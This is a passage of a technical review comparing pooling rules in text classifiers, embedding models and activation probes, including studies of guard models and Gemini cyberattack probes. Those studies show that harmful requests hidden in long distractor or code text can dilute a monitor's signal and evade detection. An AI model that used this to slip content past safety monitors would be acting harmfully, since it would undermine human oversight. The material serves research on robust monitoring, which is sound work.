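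‖μ‖² = [k + k(k − 1)(1 − C_pair)]/k² = 1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair

If two sentences have a similarity of 0.8, C_pair is 0.2 and each sentence is 0.05 from the pooled vector. If they are unrelated, with a similarity of zero, C_pair is 1 and the distance is 0.29, an angle of 45 degrees. Ten mutually unrelated sentences are each 0.68 from the pooled vector, while ten copies of one sentence are at a distance of zero.

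The theorem concerns an average over all the sentences, which can be small even when the sentence that should decide the label is far from the pooled vector. Suppose a one-sentence complaint comes with nine copies of an unrelated disclaimer. Most pairs of sentences are identical, so C_pair is only 0.2 and C_mean is only 0.09. But the complaint is at a distance of 0.89 from the pooled vector, while the disclaimer is at 0.01. Gao and colleagues suggest that boilerplate-heavy documents are relatively safe because they are repetitive. This is true of a document's overall meaning, but a classifier may need the one sentence that is not boilerplate.

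A second theorem shows that if each vector in a collection of n is replaced by its average with k others chosen at random, the average distance between the vectors falls, and falls further as k grows. Before scaling, the guaranteed fall is at most 1/n of the original distance, or 0.1% for 1,000 vectors. The large effect comes from scaling the averages, which are shorter than the original vectors, back to length 1. If sentences have an average similarity of 0.5, two texts of ten random sentences each will have a similarity of about 0.91. Averaging preserves what the sentences have in common and cancels out much of what distinguishes them, so with enough varied filler, a text with a complaint and a text without one end up with similar vectors.

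Small distances between embeddings are not necessarily a problem. Gao and colleagues found an average distance between sentences of 0.84 in the embedding model all-mpnet and 0.25 in e5-large, although the two perform about equally well in practice. A head trained on e5-large vectors learns to work with small distances. Added text is different because it shrinks the distances after training, when w and b are fixed.

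### The test on real encoders

The theorem assumes that the model encodes each sentence separately and averages the results. Real encoders process the joined text in one pass, so the theorem might not describe them. Gao and colleagues tested this with sentences from abstracts of scientific papers and the embedding model bge-large. They formed groups of ten sentences in three ways:

- consecutive sentences
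- sentences from the same document that are not next to each other
- sentences drawn at random from the whole collection.

They made 200 groups of each kind. For each group, they encoded the ten sentences separately to measure how varied the sentences were, then encoded the joined text and measured its average distance from the ten sentence vectors. The variety of the sentences and this distance had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means that both always rank the groups in the same order. Across five models and five collections, including two novels and a set of Wikipedia articles, the correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

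This rank correlation is good evidence that the pattern holds outside the idealised case. It is weaker evidence for the equation, because the equation predicts actual distances and a rank correlation compares only their order. Any encoder that represents all of its input should also produce some correlation, since one vector can't be close to ten sentences that are far apart from each other.

The headline result also comes from a model that does not use mean pooling. Gao and colleagues list the BGE family among the mean-pooled models, but the configuration file of BAAI's *bge-large-en-v1.5*, the version they tested, enables first-token pooling and disables mean pooling. The example code in the BGE documentation also uses the first token's vector. The finding doesn't depend on this one model, since all-mpnet does use mean pooling and its correlations were between 0.89 and 0.98. But because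 the same pattern appears with first-token pooling, where attention combines information from the tokens, the test cannot show whether pooling or attention causes it.

### Length or content

Researchers disagree about the cause. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, attribute it to attention. They observe that the vectors of long texts crowd into a small region, which makes the texts hard to tell apart. They treat a text's token vectors as a signal made up of the average over all the tokens and each token's deviation from that average. Attention takes weighted averages, so it shrinks the deviations. They prove that this happens at a higher rate in longer texts, until after many layers little more than the average remains. Their remedy, TempScale, adds a temperature to the softmax function and works on existing models without further training.

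Gao and colleagues agree that longer texts have more similar vectors, but argue that the main causes are pooling and changes of subject within the text. To separate length from content, they built texts of two, five or ten sentences by repeating a single sentence, joining it to the sentences that follow it, or joining it to random sentences. They measured how far the average distance between texts fell.

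Repetition had a mild effect, consecutive sentences a larger one, and random sentences the largest. For ten-sentence texts from scientific abstracts, random sentences caused a fall about three times as large as repetition did. The order was the same in three models and in both collections, the abstracts and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Consecutive and random sentences differed less in the novel, probably because consecutive sentences in a story already change subject.

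These results show that length matters much less when the content stays the same. Attention could still be a cause, because repetition barely changes its output. If every token occurs ten times, each copy gets a tenth of the weight that the single token had, and the ten copies together contribute as much as before. Without position information and special tokens, every layer would give each copy exactly the same vector as the original token. If attention were responsible, repetition should therefore still have a mild effect and varied text a larger one.

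Zhou and colleagues' remedy tests the role of attention more directly because it changes the softmax but not the text, the weights or the pooling rule. If the vectors of long texts spread out again, attention must have contributed to the crowding. Content could still matter, because long natural texts are usually also more varied.

Their explanation also has a gap for mean pooling. Shrinking each token's deviation from the average makes the tokens of one text more alike, but it need not change the average, which is what mean pooling keeps. The pooled vectors of different long texts become similar only if their averages do. Averaging over varied content would make them similar, as in Gao and colleagues' second theorem.

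The two accounts are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. A cleaner way to compare them would be to encode the sentences separately and average their vectors, then encode the joined text and measure how much further its vector moves. The averaged vector involves no attention between sentences, so any difference would be due to joint encoding. Adding a suffix in a causal model allows a similar separation, because the original tokens cannot attend to the suffix and their vectors do not change.

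Gao and colleagues also tested whether the crowding harms search. They used 1,000 single sentences to search the longer texts and checked whether the closest match was the text that began with that sentence. It almost always was when the texts repeated a single sentence. With bge-large and ten-sentence texts from the abstracts, the success rate fell to about 42% for texts made of consecutive sentences and 57% for texts made of random ones. These results overstate the harm from mixed content, because each sentence in those two conditions also appears in about nine other texts, and finding one of those counts as a failure. The random texts also did better than the consecutive ones, which is unexpected because their content is more varied.

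### Why mean pooling works as well as it does

Many of the best embedding models use mean pooling even though averaging loses so much information. Averaging also discards how the token vectors spread around their mean, so two texts with very different token vectors can have the same pooled vector. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens in real models.

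They measure it with a score for pairs of texts:

SOCM = (1 − d_μ) · d_Σ

Here d_μ is the distance between the two pooled vectors and d_Σ is the distance between the two patterns of spread, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is high when two texts have similar averages but different spreads, which is when averaging hides a real difference. The score was computed for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts, in four general-purpose transformers and in eight embedding models derived from them by contrastive fine-tuning, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart.

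| Original model | Its average SOCM | Average SOCM of the embedding models derived from it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Seven of the eight embedding models score lower than the models they came from, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 is the exception. On a second collection, of web passages, the nomic embedding model also became slightly worse, with its score rising from 0.110 to 0.133.

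Hara and colleagues' explanation is that in fine-tuned encoders, the token vectors of a text lie close to their average, so averaging discards little spread. They prove that such concentration leads to a low SOCM. When they compared BERT with GTE-base layer by layer, attention tended to reduce the spread in both, but in the last layers of GTE-base the residual connection carried over much less of the earlier spread than in BERT. Why contrastive training has this effect remains an open question. They suggest this may be because the training objective uses only the pooled vector, which rewards the model for putting useful information where the average will keep it.

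Models with a lower SOCM also tended to do better on a standard set of 41 embedding tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.68. This is suggestive, but it comes from only 12 models, four of which are general-purpose transformers without contrastive fine-tuning. Part of the correlation may arise because training a model to produce embeddings makes it better at embedding tasks.

None of this resolves the concern about added text, because Hara and colleagues compare separate texts and never add unrelated material to one. Their metric concerns information that the average leaves out, whereas dilution moves the average itself. Suppose that in a causal model, every token of a complaint had the same vector and every token of its footer had another. Averaging either text alone would lose no information about the spread of its token vectors, but adding the footer would still move the average towards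 the footer's vector, exactly as the dilution formula predicts. Good separation between unrelated texts could even make dilution worse, because a footer vector further from the complaint's would move the average further.

In a bidirectional encoder, concentration may mean that the token vectors from both the complaint and the footer end up close to one shared vector. Whether the label stays the same depends on where that vector lies, which SOCM does not measure. A different pooling rule might not help much, since the complaint's token vectors would no longer be distinct from the footer's.

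The ten-sentence experiment by Gao and colleagues is the closest to a direct test. It included e5-large and gte-large, larger relatives of the E5 and GTE models that did best on SOCM. In both, the joined text's vector moved further from the sentences' vectors as the sentences became more varied, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.97. Dilution therefore still appears to affect the kind of encoder that avoids the problem Hara and colleagues describe.

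## First-token, last-token, maximum and attention pooling

Mean pooling dilutes the original text because it gives every token the same weight. Other common pooling rules use a single token's representation or weights that depend on the content. The choice of rule affects how much added text it takes to flip a label and, in some cases, which kind of error is likely.

### First-token pooling

With first-token pooling, the pooled vector is the final-layer vector of the classification token at the start of the input:

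z = h₁

The classification token is the same in every input, so its starting vector contains no information about the text. The head can use only the information that reaches that vector through attention. In each layer, the classification token receives Σⱼ α₁ⱼvⱼ, the sum of the tokens' value vectors vⱼ weighted by the attention weights α₁ⱼ. Added text takes some of the weight and, because the model is bidirectional, also changes the value vectors of the original tokens from the second layer onwards.

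If the classification token gave equal weight to every token in a single layer, the result would resemble mean pooling. Fine-tuning can make it give more weight to words that matter for the task. But with several layers, the weights in any one layer don't show how much information from the original text reaches the classification token. Other tokens can pick up information about the complaint in early layers and pass it on later, so "never" can still influence the output even if its final-layer weight is low. The flip formula for mean pooling has no simple equivalent here, and added text can move the score in either direction.

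First-token pooling cannot work in a causal model. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every input, and so is the score the head computes from it.

### Last-token pooling

*On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, describes last-token pooling as the most common way to get a text vector from a causal model, since only the final token can draw on the whole input. For an input of n tokens, the rule is

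z = hₙ

In the parcel example, the last token is "arrived", with the vector (1.2, 0.8) and a score of 1.1, so the label is positive. If a footer follows, the four message vectors stay the same, but the head uses only the vector of the footer's final token. If that vector is (0.3, 0.9), the score is −0.8 and the label flips. Mean pooling needed five footer tokens to flip the label, but with last-token pooling one can be enough if its vector carries too little information about the complaint. If a prefix is added instead, the head still uses the vector for "arrived", but that vector changes.

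Developers can control which token's vector the head uses. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, adds an end-of-sequence token to every input and uses its vector. *ReverseEOL* (2026), a method for getting embeddings without further training, wraps each text in a fixed prompt template. If the template continues after the text, the head always uses the vector of the same closing token, whether or not the text ends in a legal footer. The original text still affects that vector only through attention.

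As the input grows, softmax dispersion leaves less of the last token's attention for the original text. *LongGuard* (2026) measured this loss in six guard models. It placed an unsafe passage inside distractor text and recorded the attention weights of the token that produces the verdict, averaged over attention heads and layers. As the distractor text grew, attention shifted from the unsafe passage to the distractors, not to the fixed parts of the prompt. In a control that repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding distractors, the passage received a larger share of attention at about 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so length alone did not cause the loss.

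Text at the end may have an especially large effect. *Causal2Vec* (2025), a method for adapting causal models to produce embeddings, cites earlier findings that the end-of-sequence vector depends heavily on the tokens just before it. A long footer would then do harm out of proportion to its share of the tokens.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, compare last-token and mean pooling mathematically. They ask how much the pooled vector changes when the starting vector of input token i changes slightly. Their theorem gives an upper limit for each rule:

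last token: K · Aₙᵢ

mean: (K/n) · Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ

K is a constant that depends on the depth of the model. Aⱼᵢ describes how much of token i reaches token j over all the layers, and for any receiving token j these values add up to 1. An input token affects the output of last-token pooling only if its influence reaches the last position, while under mean pooling it can contribute through every position it influences.

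Both limits sum to K over all the input tokens, so the two rules differ in how they distribute sensitivity, and the theorem does not imply that mean pooling is more sensitive overall. Both are upper limits, and the actual sensitivity of either rule could be far lower.

The same study's experiments support mean pooling more clearly. Ding and colleagues joined sentences into longer texts and tested how well the vectors matched human similarity judgements. Last-token vectors became much worse as the texts grew, while mean-pooled vectors were more stable. In document search, mean pooling beat last-token pooling on all seven collections with all three language models. With Mistral-7B on SciFact, mean pooling scored 42.10 and last-token pooling scored 0.35.

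These models were not trained as embedding models, which probably explains much of the difference. *ReverseEOL* notes that the last vector of such a model is geared towards predicting the next token rather than summarising the text. A head trained on frozen vectors has the same difficulty. McKenzie and colleagues found that their last-token probe performed consistently poorly at spotting high-stakes conversations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* argues that pooling over many positions can recover information that no single position keeps, because each vector contains only a compressed, filtered version of the earlier text.

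Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* found that the end-of-sequence token was more effective than mean pooling after the model was trained for its task. Training can make the last token's representation carry the information the classification head uses, but only for the kinds of input in the training data. If those inputs never ended with long unrelated passages, nothing in training would have taught the model to ignore such passages.

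### The maximum of the token scores

A classifier can score each token and keep only the highest score:

S = maxᵢ (w·hᵢ + b)

In "My parcel never arrived", the token scores including the bias are −0.7, 0.7, 2.9 and 1.1, so their maximum, S, is 2.9. If a footer follows the message in a causal model, these four scores stay the same and the footer only adds more candidates for the maximum. S can rise but not fall, so a suffix of any length cannot turn a positive label negative. The same is true of the average of a fixed number of top scores. It is also true of the probe from Kramár and colleagues that keeps the highest-scoring tokens, because it takes a separate maximum for each of several scoring rules and adds them up.

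The guarantee holds only if the added text leaves the existing token vectors unchanged. A prefix in a causal model, or any added text in a bidirectional one, can change the vector for "never" and lower its score.

The main risk with a suffix is a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an irrelevant token scores above the threshold. One such token stays below it with probability 1 − p. If the tokens are independent, all m added tokens stay below it with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

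1 − (1 − p)^m

For small p, this is close to 1 − e^(−pm). With p = 0.00001, or one token in 100,000, the chance is about 1% for 1,000 added tokens, 10% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000. Even a very low token-level error rate can therefore make the classifier unreliable on very long inputs.

Real token scores are not independent because neighbouring tokens share context, so false high scores probably come in clusters. If they always came in runs of ten, with the same overall rate, 100,000 tokens would contain 0.1 runs on average, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 10% instead of 63%. However the scores depend on each other, this chance is at most mp, which is 1% for 1,000 tokens.

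The value of p also varies with the subject. A cyberattack detector is more likely to react to a token in a security manual than to one in a recipe. A single word can decide the label even when the classifier doesn't use the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues' attention-pooling probe gave a high-stakes label to a harmless question about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. Removing the word "emergency" reversed the label.

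To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for 100,000 independent tokens, the threshold must be high enough that p, the chance of any one token exceeding it, is about one in ten million. The strongest token in a genuine complaint may not reach a threshold that high. A developer who sets one threshold for all lengths has to accept more false alarms on long texts or more misses on short ones.

Some classifiers use a different rule that is also called max pooling. It takes the maximum of each number in the vectors separately and then applies the head to the result:

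zₖ = maxᵢ hᵢₖ

Here hᵢₖ is the k-th number in the vector of token i. With this rule, a suffix can lower the score unless all the head's weights are zero or positive. The parcel message has the pooled vector (1.8, 0.8), with the first number from "never" and the second from "arrived", and its score is 2.3. If a footer token has the vector (0.3, 3.5), the pooled vector becomes (1.8, 3.5). The second number has a negative weight in the head, so the score falls to −0.4 and the label flips.

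*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) uses an element-wise maximum to detect false statements in a language model's answers. A small network turns each token vector into a list of features and replaces negative values with zero. The detector then takes each feature's maximum over the tokens, so the values it passes to a linear head can come from different parts of the answer.

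Fujikawa and Sato base their argument for the maximum on training. A classifier learns by following the gradient, which describes how the score responds to small changes in the weights. If only a few tokens matter, averaging divides their contribution to the gradient by the number of tokens, T. Fujikawa and Sato prove that, up to a constant factor, the squared size of the gradient is at least (T/s)² times larger with the maximum than with the mean, where s is the largest number of informative tokens for any one feature. If ten of 1,000 tokens are informative, this factor is on the order of 10,000.

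The proof assumes that uninformative tokens have feature values of exactly zero, so they can't cause false alarms. It helps explain why a detector that uses the maximum can be trained on sparse evidence, but it doesn't show that unrelated text will leave the trained detector's output unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the detector's gains over fixed-position probes were larger on LongFact, where answers could have up to 1,024 tokens, but these were complete answers to factual prompts rather than short texts with filler around them.

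### Attention pooling

Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the token vectors, with weights that depend on their content:

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

The classifier learns a query vector q in training and gives more weight to tokens whose vectors match it. A linear head then predicts the label from the weighted token vectors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains the query and the head together, then averages the scores from three training runs.

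The benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose n relevant tokens all have an attention score d higher than the m other tokens. After the exponential, each relevant token counts e^d times as much as each of the others. Together, the relevant tokens have the share

ne^d / (ne^d + m)

With ten relevant tokens and a gap of 4, e^d is about 55:

| Other tokens | Relevant share with mean pooling | Relevant share with attention pooling |
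|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | 9% | 85% |
| 546 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Attention pooling therefore delays dilution but does not prevent it. The flip threshold rises by the same factor. In the earlier example, where a 40-token message had an average score of 1.2 and the added text averaged −0.4, mean pooling flipped the label at the 120th added token. With attention pooling, if each message token's attention score is 4 higher than each added token's, the label flips at the 6,552nd. Keeping half the weight on ten tokens among 100,000 others would require an attention-score gap of 9.2. This is the same softmax dispersion that occurs inside the transformer.

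The calculation assumes that the query gives relevant tokens higher scores. If a single added token had an attention score 4 higher than each of ten relevant ones, it would take 85% of the weight. In a milder case from McKenzie and colleagues, one word in a prompt strongly suggested high stakes, but their probe gave most of its attention to words that suggested low stakes and labelled the prompt low-stakes. They also found that putting a high-stakes request in a low-stakes context could reduce the probe's score. These examples were hand-written, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

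McKenzie and colleagues also tested a rule that weights each token in proportion to exp(sᵢ/φ), where sᵢ is the token's own score. A very large φ gives nearly equal weights, as in mean pooling, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. With φ = 5, this rule, attention pooling and mean pooling were the three best on their conversations. The differences between the three were small, probably because the evidence in these conversations was often spread over many tokens, which makes it less useful to concentrate the weight on a few.

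### Signal among distractors

Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, offers a general way to compare pooling rules. The correct answer depends on only k of an input's N vectors. These k vectors are the signal, the rest are noise, and the share of signal is k/N. A good pooled vector should stay close to the signal vectors, so Brothers defines signal loss as the average squared distance between the pooled vector and each signal vector.

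Signal loss is lowest when the pooled vector is the average of the signal vectors, so the ideal rule gives each of the k signal vectors a weight of 1/k and each noise vector a weight of zero. Ordinary averaging uses these weights only if there is no noise, though it also produces the ideal vector if signal and noise have the same average. The element-wise maximum produces the ideal vector only if there is one signal vector and it has the highest value in every position. Brothers concludes that averaging suits inputs that are mostly signal, the maximum suits inputs with very little signal, and either can fail badly when the proportion of signal changes.

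The proposed alternative, adaptive pooling, is attention pooling with a query taken from the input itself, ideally from a vector known to be signal. Since signal vectors should resemble each other more than they resemble noise, such a query should give them higher attention scores. Brothers proves limits on how far the weights can be from the ideal. Let M be the gap between the lowest signal score and the highest noise score, D the gap between the highest signal score and the lowest noise score, and ε the spread of the signal scores. The weight of each signal vector then lies between

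1 / (1 + (k − 1)e^ε + (N − k)e^(−M))

and

1 / (1 + (k − 1)e^(−ε) + (N − k)e^(−D))

The weights approach the ideal 1/k as M grows and ε shrinks. Brothers states the theorem for any share of signal, but the limits depend on the number of noise vectors. If all signal scores are equal and all noise scores are equal, both limits become 1/(k + (N − k)e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the signal and noise scores. Multiplying this by k gives the same share as in the attention-pooling example. With ten signal vectors, a gap of 4 and 100,000 noise vectors, each signal vector gets a weight of 0.0005 instead of 0.1. The theorem therefore allows as much dilution as before unless the gap grows with the input.

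Brothers tested the rules first on artificial data. Each input had 128 points with 16 numbers each, and one point carried a mark. A 12-layer transformer had to predict the average position of the k points closest to the marked one. The table gives the signal loss for several values of k, where lower is better:

| Signal points out of 128 | Maximum | Average | Class token | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
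| 1 | 0.066 | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| 32 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 0.068 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 128 | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

When 4 to 32 points were signal, adaptive pooling had roughly one-eighth to one-eleventh the loss of the next best rule. The class token, which works like first-token pooling, was slightly worse than averaging at every level. The results for maximum pooling are less certain because their standard deviation over five training runs exceeded their mean at every level. Some runs probably failed while others did well.

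These results are weaker evidence about added text than Brothers's term for the failures, "collapse", suggests. Brothers trained a separate network for each value of k, so each could adapt to its own share of signal. Added text changes that share after training, when the query and the head are fixed. The loss also depends on the network's size. In a smaller version with 32 points, widening the network's vectors from 16 to 64 numbers reduced the loss of averaging from 0.086 to 0.004 when only one point was signal. Adaptive pooling still did better, at 0.001. In a deeper network, no pooling rule was best throughout.

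The study's main applications are in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In a simulated game of tag, a predator had to catch three prey while the number of irrelevant obstacles grew. The final reward fell by 77.4% with averaging, 70.4% with the class token, 60.7% with the maximum and 50.9% with adaptive pooling. In another game, a program had to stay near the centre of a group of moving objects while ignoring stationary ones. Adaptive pooling performed equally well at every noise level. The maximum performed worst, even when there was little signal, where the theory favours it.

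In BoxWorld, a puzzle about finding keys and opening boxes, maximum pooling did best when the input contained only the relevant objects, at most eight vectors. When the input included every square of the grid, 50 vectors in total, maximum pooling did worst and adaptive pooling did best. Brothers attributes maximum pooling's success on the smaller input to the goal being white, the colour with the highest possible value in every channel.

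The differences were smaller on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 84.5% with the class token, 87.2% with averaging, 87.7% with the maximum and 88.0% with adaptive pooling. The choice of query mattered more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy there was 61.2% with a query from the centre of the image, 59.6% with plain averaging and 57.1% with a query from the corner.

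This dependence on the query is the main obstacle to applying the results to text. In a game, the program's own position is always relevant and can serve as the query, but nothing in an email marks which part is the complaint. Attention-pooling probes use one learned query for all inputs. Brothers argues that this is less reliable because the query cannot adapt to each input. The average of all vectors could also serve as the query, and it did well on the images. In text, however, a long footer would shift the average towards its own vectors, and Brothers also warns that such a query depends on the share of noise.

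### Unrelated sentences in recurrent networks

An older study, *Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020), did test pooling with unrelated text. It used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. The networks read each text once forwards and once backwards, and without pooling the classifier received only the final state of each pass. The study compared this with averaging all the states, taking their element-wise maximum and applying attention pooling. It also proposed max-attention, which uses the element-wise maximum as the query, so each text gets a different query.

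Maini and colleagues trained the classifiers on 10,000 ordinary film reviews and added random Wikipedia sentences only at test time. They placed the review at the beginning, middle or end of the combined text and increased the amount of Wikipedia text relative to the length of the review. Accuracy fell markedly for mean pooling and for the network without pooling. Maximum pooling and both kinds of attention pooling were much more robust in all three positions. Results were similar in a test that sorted Amazon reviews by product category.

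In a second experiment, they trained new classifiers on texts in which Wikipedia sentences made up 66% of the words. The following accuracies are for film reviews in the middle of the text, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Rule | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 49.6% | 50.3% |
| Mean | 69.8% | 84.1% |
| Maximum | 64.5% | 86.0% |
| Attention | 75.0% | 86.7% |
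| Max-attention | 75.4% | 86.8% |

With enough training examples, even classifiers with mean pooling became accurate on text that was two-thirds irrelevant. Max pooling is robust to irrelevant text at test time, but it needed more data than the other pooling rules to train on noisy text. On the Amazon task with 1,000 examples, the Wikipedia text reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 17.0% with max pooling and from 44.8% to 34.4% with mean pooling. With 25,000 examples, both reached about 80%.

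Maini and colleagues also tried RoBERTa briefly and found that replacing the classification token with other pooling rules changed accuracy on film reviews by only about 0.2%. They took this as a reason to limit the study to recurrent networks. But rules that perform similarly well on ordinary reviews can still respond differently to added text. In recurrent networks trained on 10,000 ordinary reviews, mean pooling reached 87.1% accuracy and max pooling 87.8%, yet mean pooling lost far more accuracy when Wikipedia sentences appeared at test time.

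## Pooling rules compared on very long prompts

On a long enough input, mean pooling should miss a short positive passage and max pooling should flag harmless text. Kramár and colleagues found both failures in their January 2026 study of activation probes for Gemini. They compared pooling rules on the same model and task, using test prompts close to the longest that Gemini accepts.

### Training on short prompts

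Every probe used the same middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests. The training set had 1,928 positive prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 positive conversations with several turns. For each design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting values and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

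The researchers also set the threshold on the validation data, by minimising a weighted error in which the false alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts had a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. The validation prompts were short too, so the threshold was not adjusted to long inputs.

To make long harmless prompts, the researchers took ordinary coding requests as the original text and asked Gemini to name code repositories on related subjects. They used the repositories' code as the added text, placing it before or after each request until the prompt was near Gemini's length limit, for an average of over 900,000 tokens. They built the long positive prompts in a similar way from harmful requests, which they put at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

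The test included 812 long harmless prompts. The number of long positive prompts is less clear, because the researchers removed many that overlapped with the training data. Nearly all the published miss rates are consistent with a set of 231, in which each miss adds 0.43 percentage points.

### Exponential averages and rolling windows

Two of the rules in the comparison average the scores over a short stretch of text and then take the maximum of those averages. The first is exponential-average pooling, which Cunningham and colleagues proposed because their mean-pooled probes did worse on long inputs, where the harmful content could be a tiny fraction of the text. They train a linear probe with mean pooling as usual. When the probe is in use, it keeps a running average of the token scores sₜ:

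E₀ = 0, Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁

The decision score is the highest value that the moving average E reaches. With α = 0.5, the newest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the last four tokens together have 94% of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues apply the sigmoid function to each token score before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores.

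Rolling-window pooling gives equal weight to a fixed number of neighbouring tokens, w. McKenzie and colleagues introduced it for activation probes, with w = 40:

S = maxᵢ (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊w₋₁)/w

The tokens of "My parcel never arrived" score −0.7, 0.7, 2.9 and 1.1, including the bias. A window of two tokens has three possible positions, with averages of 0.0, 1.8 and 2.0, and the decision score is the highest of these, 2.0. A window of one token gives the maximum, 2.9, and a window of four gives the mean, 1.0. The exponential average of the same scores peaks at 1.54.

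If a footer follows the message in a causal model, the windows that lie entirely inside the message keep their averages, so with w = 2 the score cannot fall below 2.0, however long the footer is. A window longer than the message still causes some dilution. With w = 10 and footer tokens that score −0.8 each, the best window contains the four message tokens and six footer tokens. Its average is −0.08, so the label flips, but a longer footer cannot lower the score further.

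Averaging also protects against isolated high scores. If one footer token scores 5 and its neighbours score −0.8, taking the maximum gives 5 and raises a false alarm, while averaging over a ten-token window that includes the footer token gives −0.22. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average over a sliding window when training their probes for the same reason.

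A long prompt still offers many more chances for a false alarm. If the token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 900,000 would typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, while the highest average of ten neighbouring tokens would be only about 1.5 above it. Averaging probably helps less in practice, because neighbouring tokens share context and tend to have high scores together.

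The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines a window of ten tokens with attention pooling:

1. A small neural network transforms each token vector.
2. The probe computes an attention score aⱼ and a value vⱼ for each token from the result.
3. In each window, it takes the weighted average Σ exp(aⱼ)vⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ), with both sums over the ten tokens in that window.
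4. It keeps the highest of these averages.

The probe has ten attention heads, each with its own attention scores and values. Tokens outside a window take no weight from those inside it, so a million tokens of code elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute a window that contains the request. The attention scores determine how much the rule resembles a maximum. A window's average is an ordinary mean when the scores are equal, and is close to a single token's value when that token's score is far above the others.

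### Misses and false alarms

The table compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same prompts together with an instruction to classify them.

| Classifier | Misses, short positive prompts | Misses, long positive prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Exponential average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
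| Maximum, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window, 10 heads (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Rolling window, 20 heads | 11.4% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe with mean pooling labelled almost every long prompt negative, so it was nearly useless on long positive prompts, and its low false alarm rate is not evidence of accuracy. Mean pooling heavily dilutes a short request in a prompt this long. A 100-token request has a weight of about 0.01% in the average of a 900,000-token prompt.

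Attention pooling failed for a similar reason. To keep half the weight, ten relevant tokens must have attention scores that exceed those of the other tokens by 4.6 in a 1,000-token prompt and by 11.4 in a 900,000-token one. Training a probe on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap.

Most of these misses came from the pooling step, because the token vectors still contained the evidence. The exponential-average probe is a linear probe trained with mean pooling. It differs from the mean-pooled probe only in its final step, yet it missed 1.7% of the long positive prompts, compared with 99.1% for the mean-pooled probe. The researchers also trained a probe with attention pooling and then replaced the weighted average with a maximum at test time. Misses on long prompts fell from 87.9% to zero, but false alarms rose from zero to 44.0%. The two versions may have different weights,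 since the researchers chose the best random start for each separately, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Kramár and colleagues write that attention pooling over-triggers on long inputs, which would mean too many false alarms, but their table shows no false alarms on long harmless prompts and a very high miss rate. The table is probably right, because they also argue that taking the maximum helps by keeping a small harmful passage from being diluted, and dilution causes misses.

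The maximum probes fail in the opposite way, by producing false alarms. They add up the maximum from each head, and each maximum tends to rise with the length of the text, so more heads can mean a larger total rise. This may partly explain why 20 heads produced far more false alarms than 10. Chance may also have contributed, since probes with maximum pooling varied widely between random starts.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. When the researchers gave misses a fifth of their original weight, the 20-head maximum probe wrongly flagged 23.4% of long harmless prompts, down from 82.1%, but its misses on short positive prompts rose from 9.5% to 18.3%. On long prompts, the selected rolling-window probe's false alarms fell from 1.2% to 0.4% and its misses rose from 3.0% to 10.0%.

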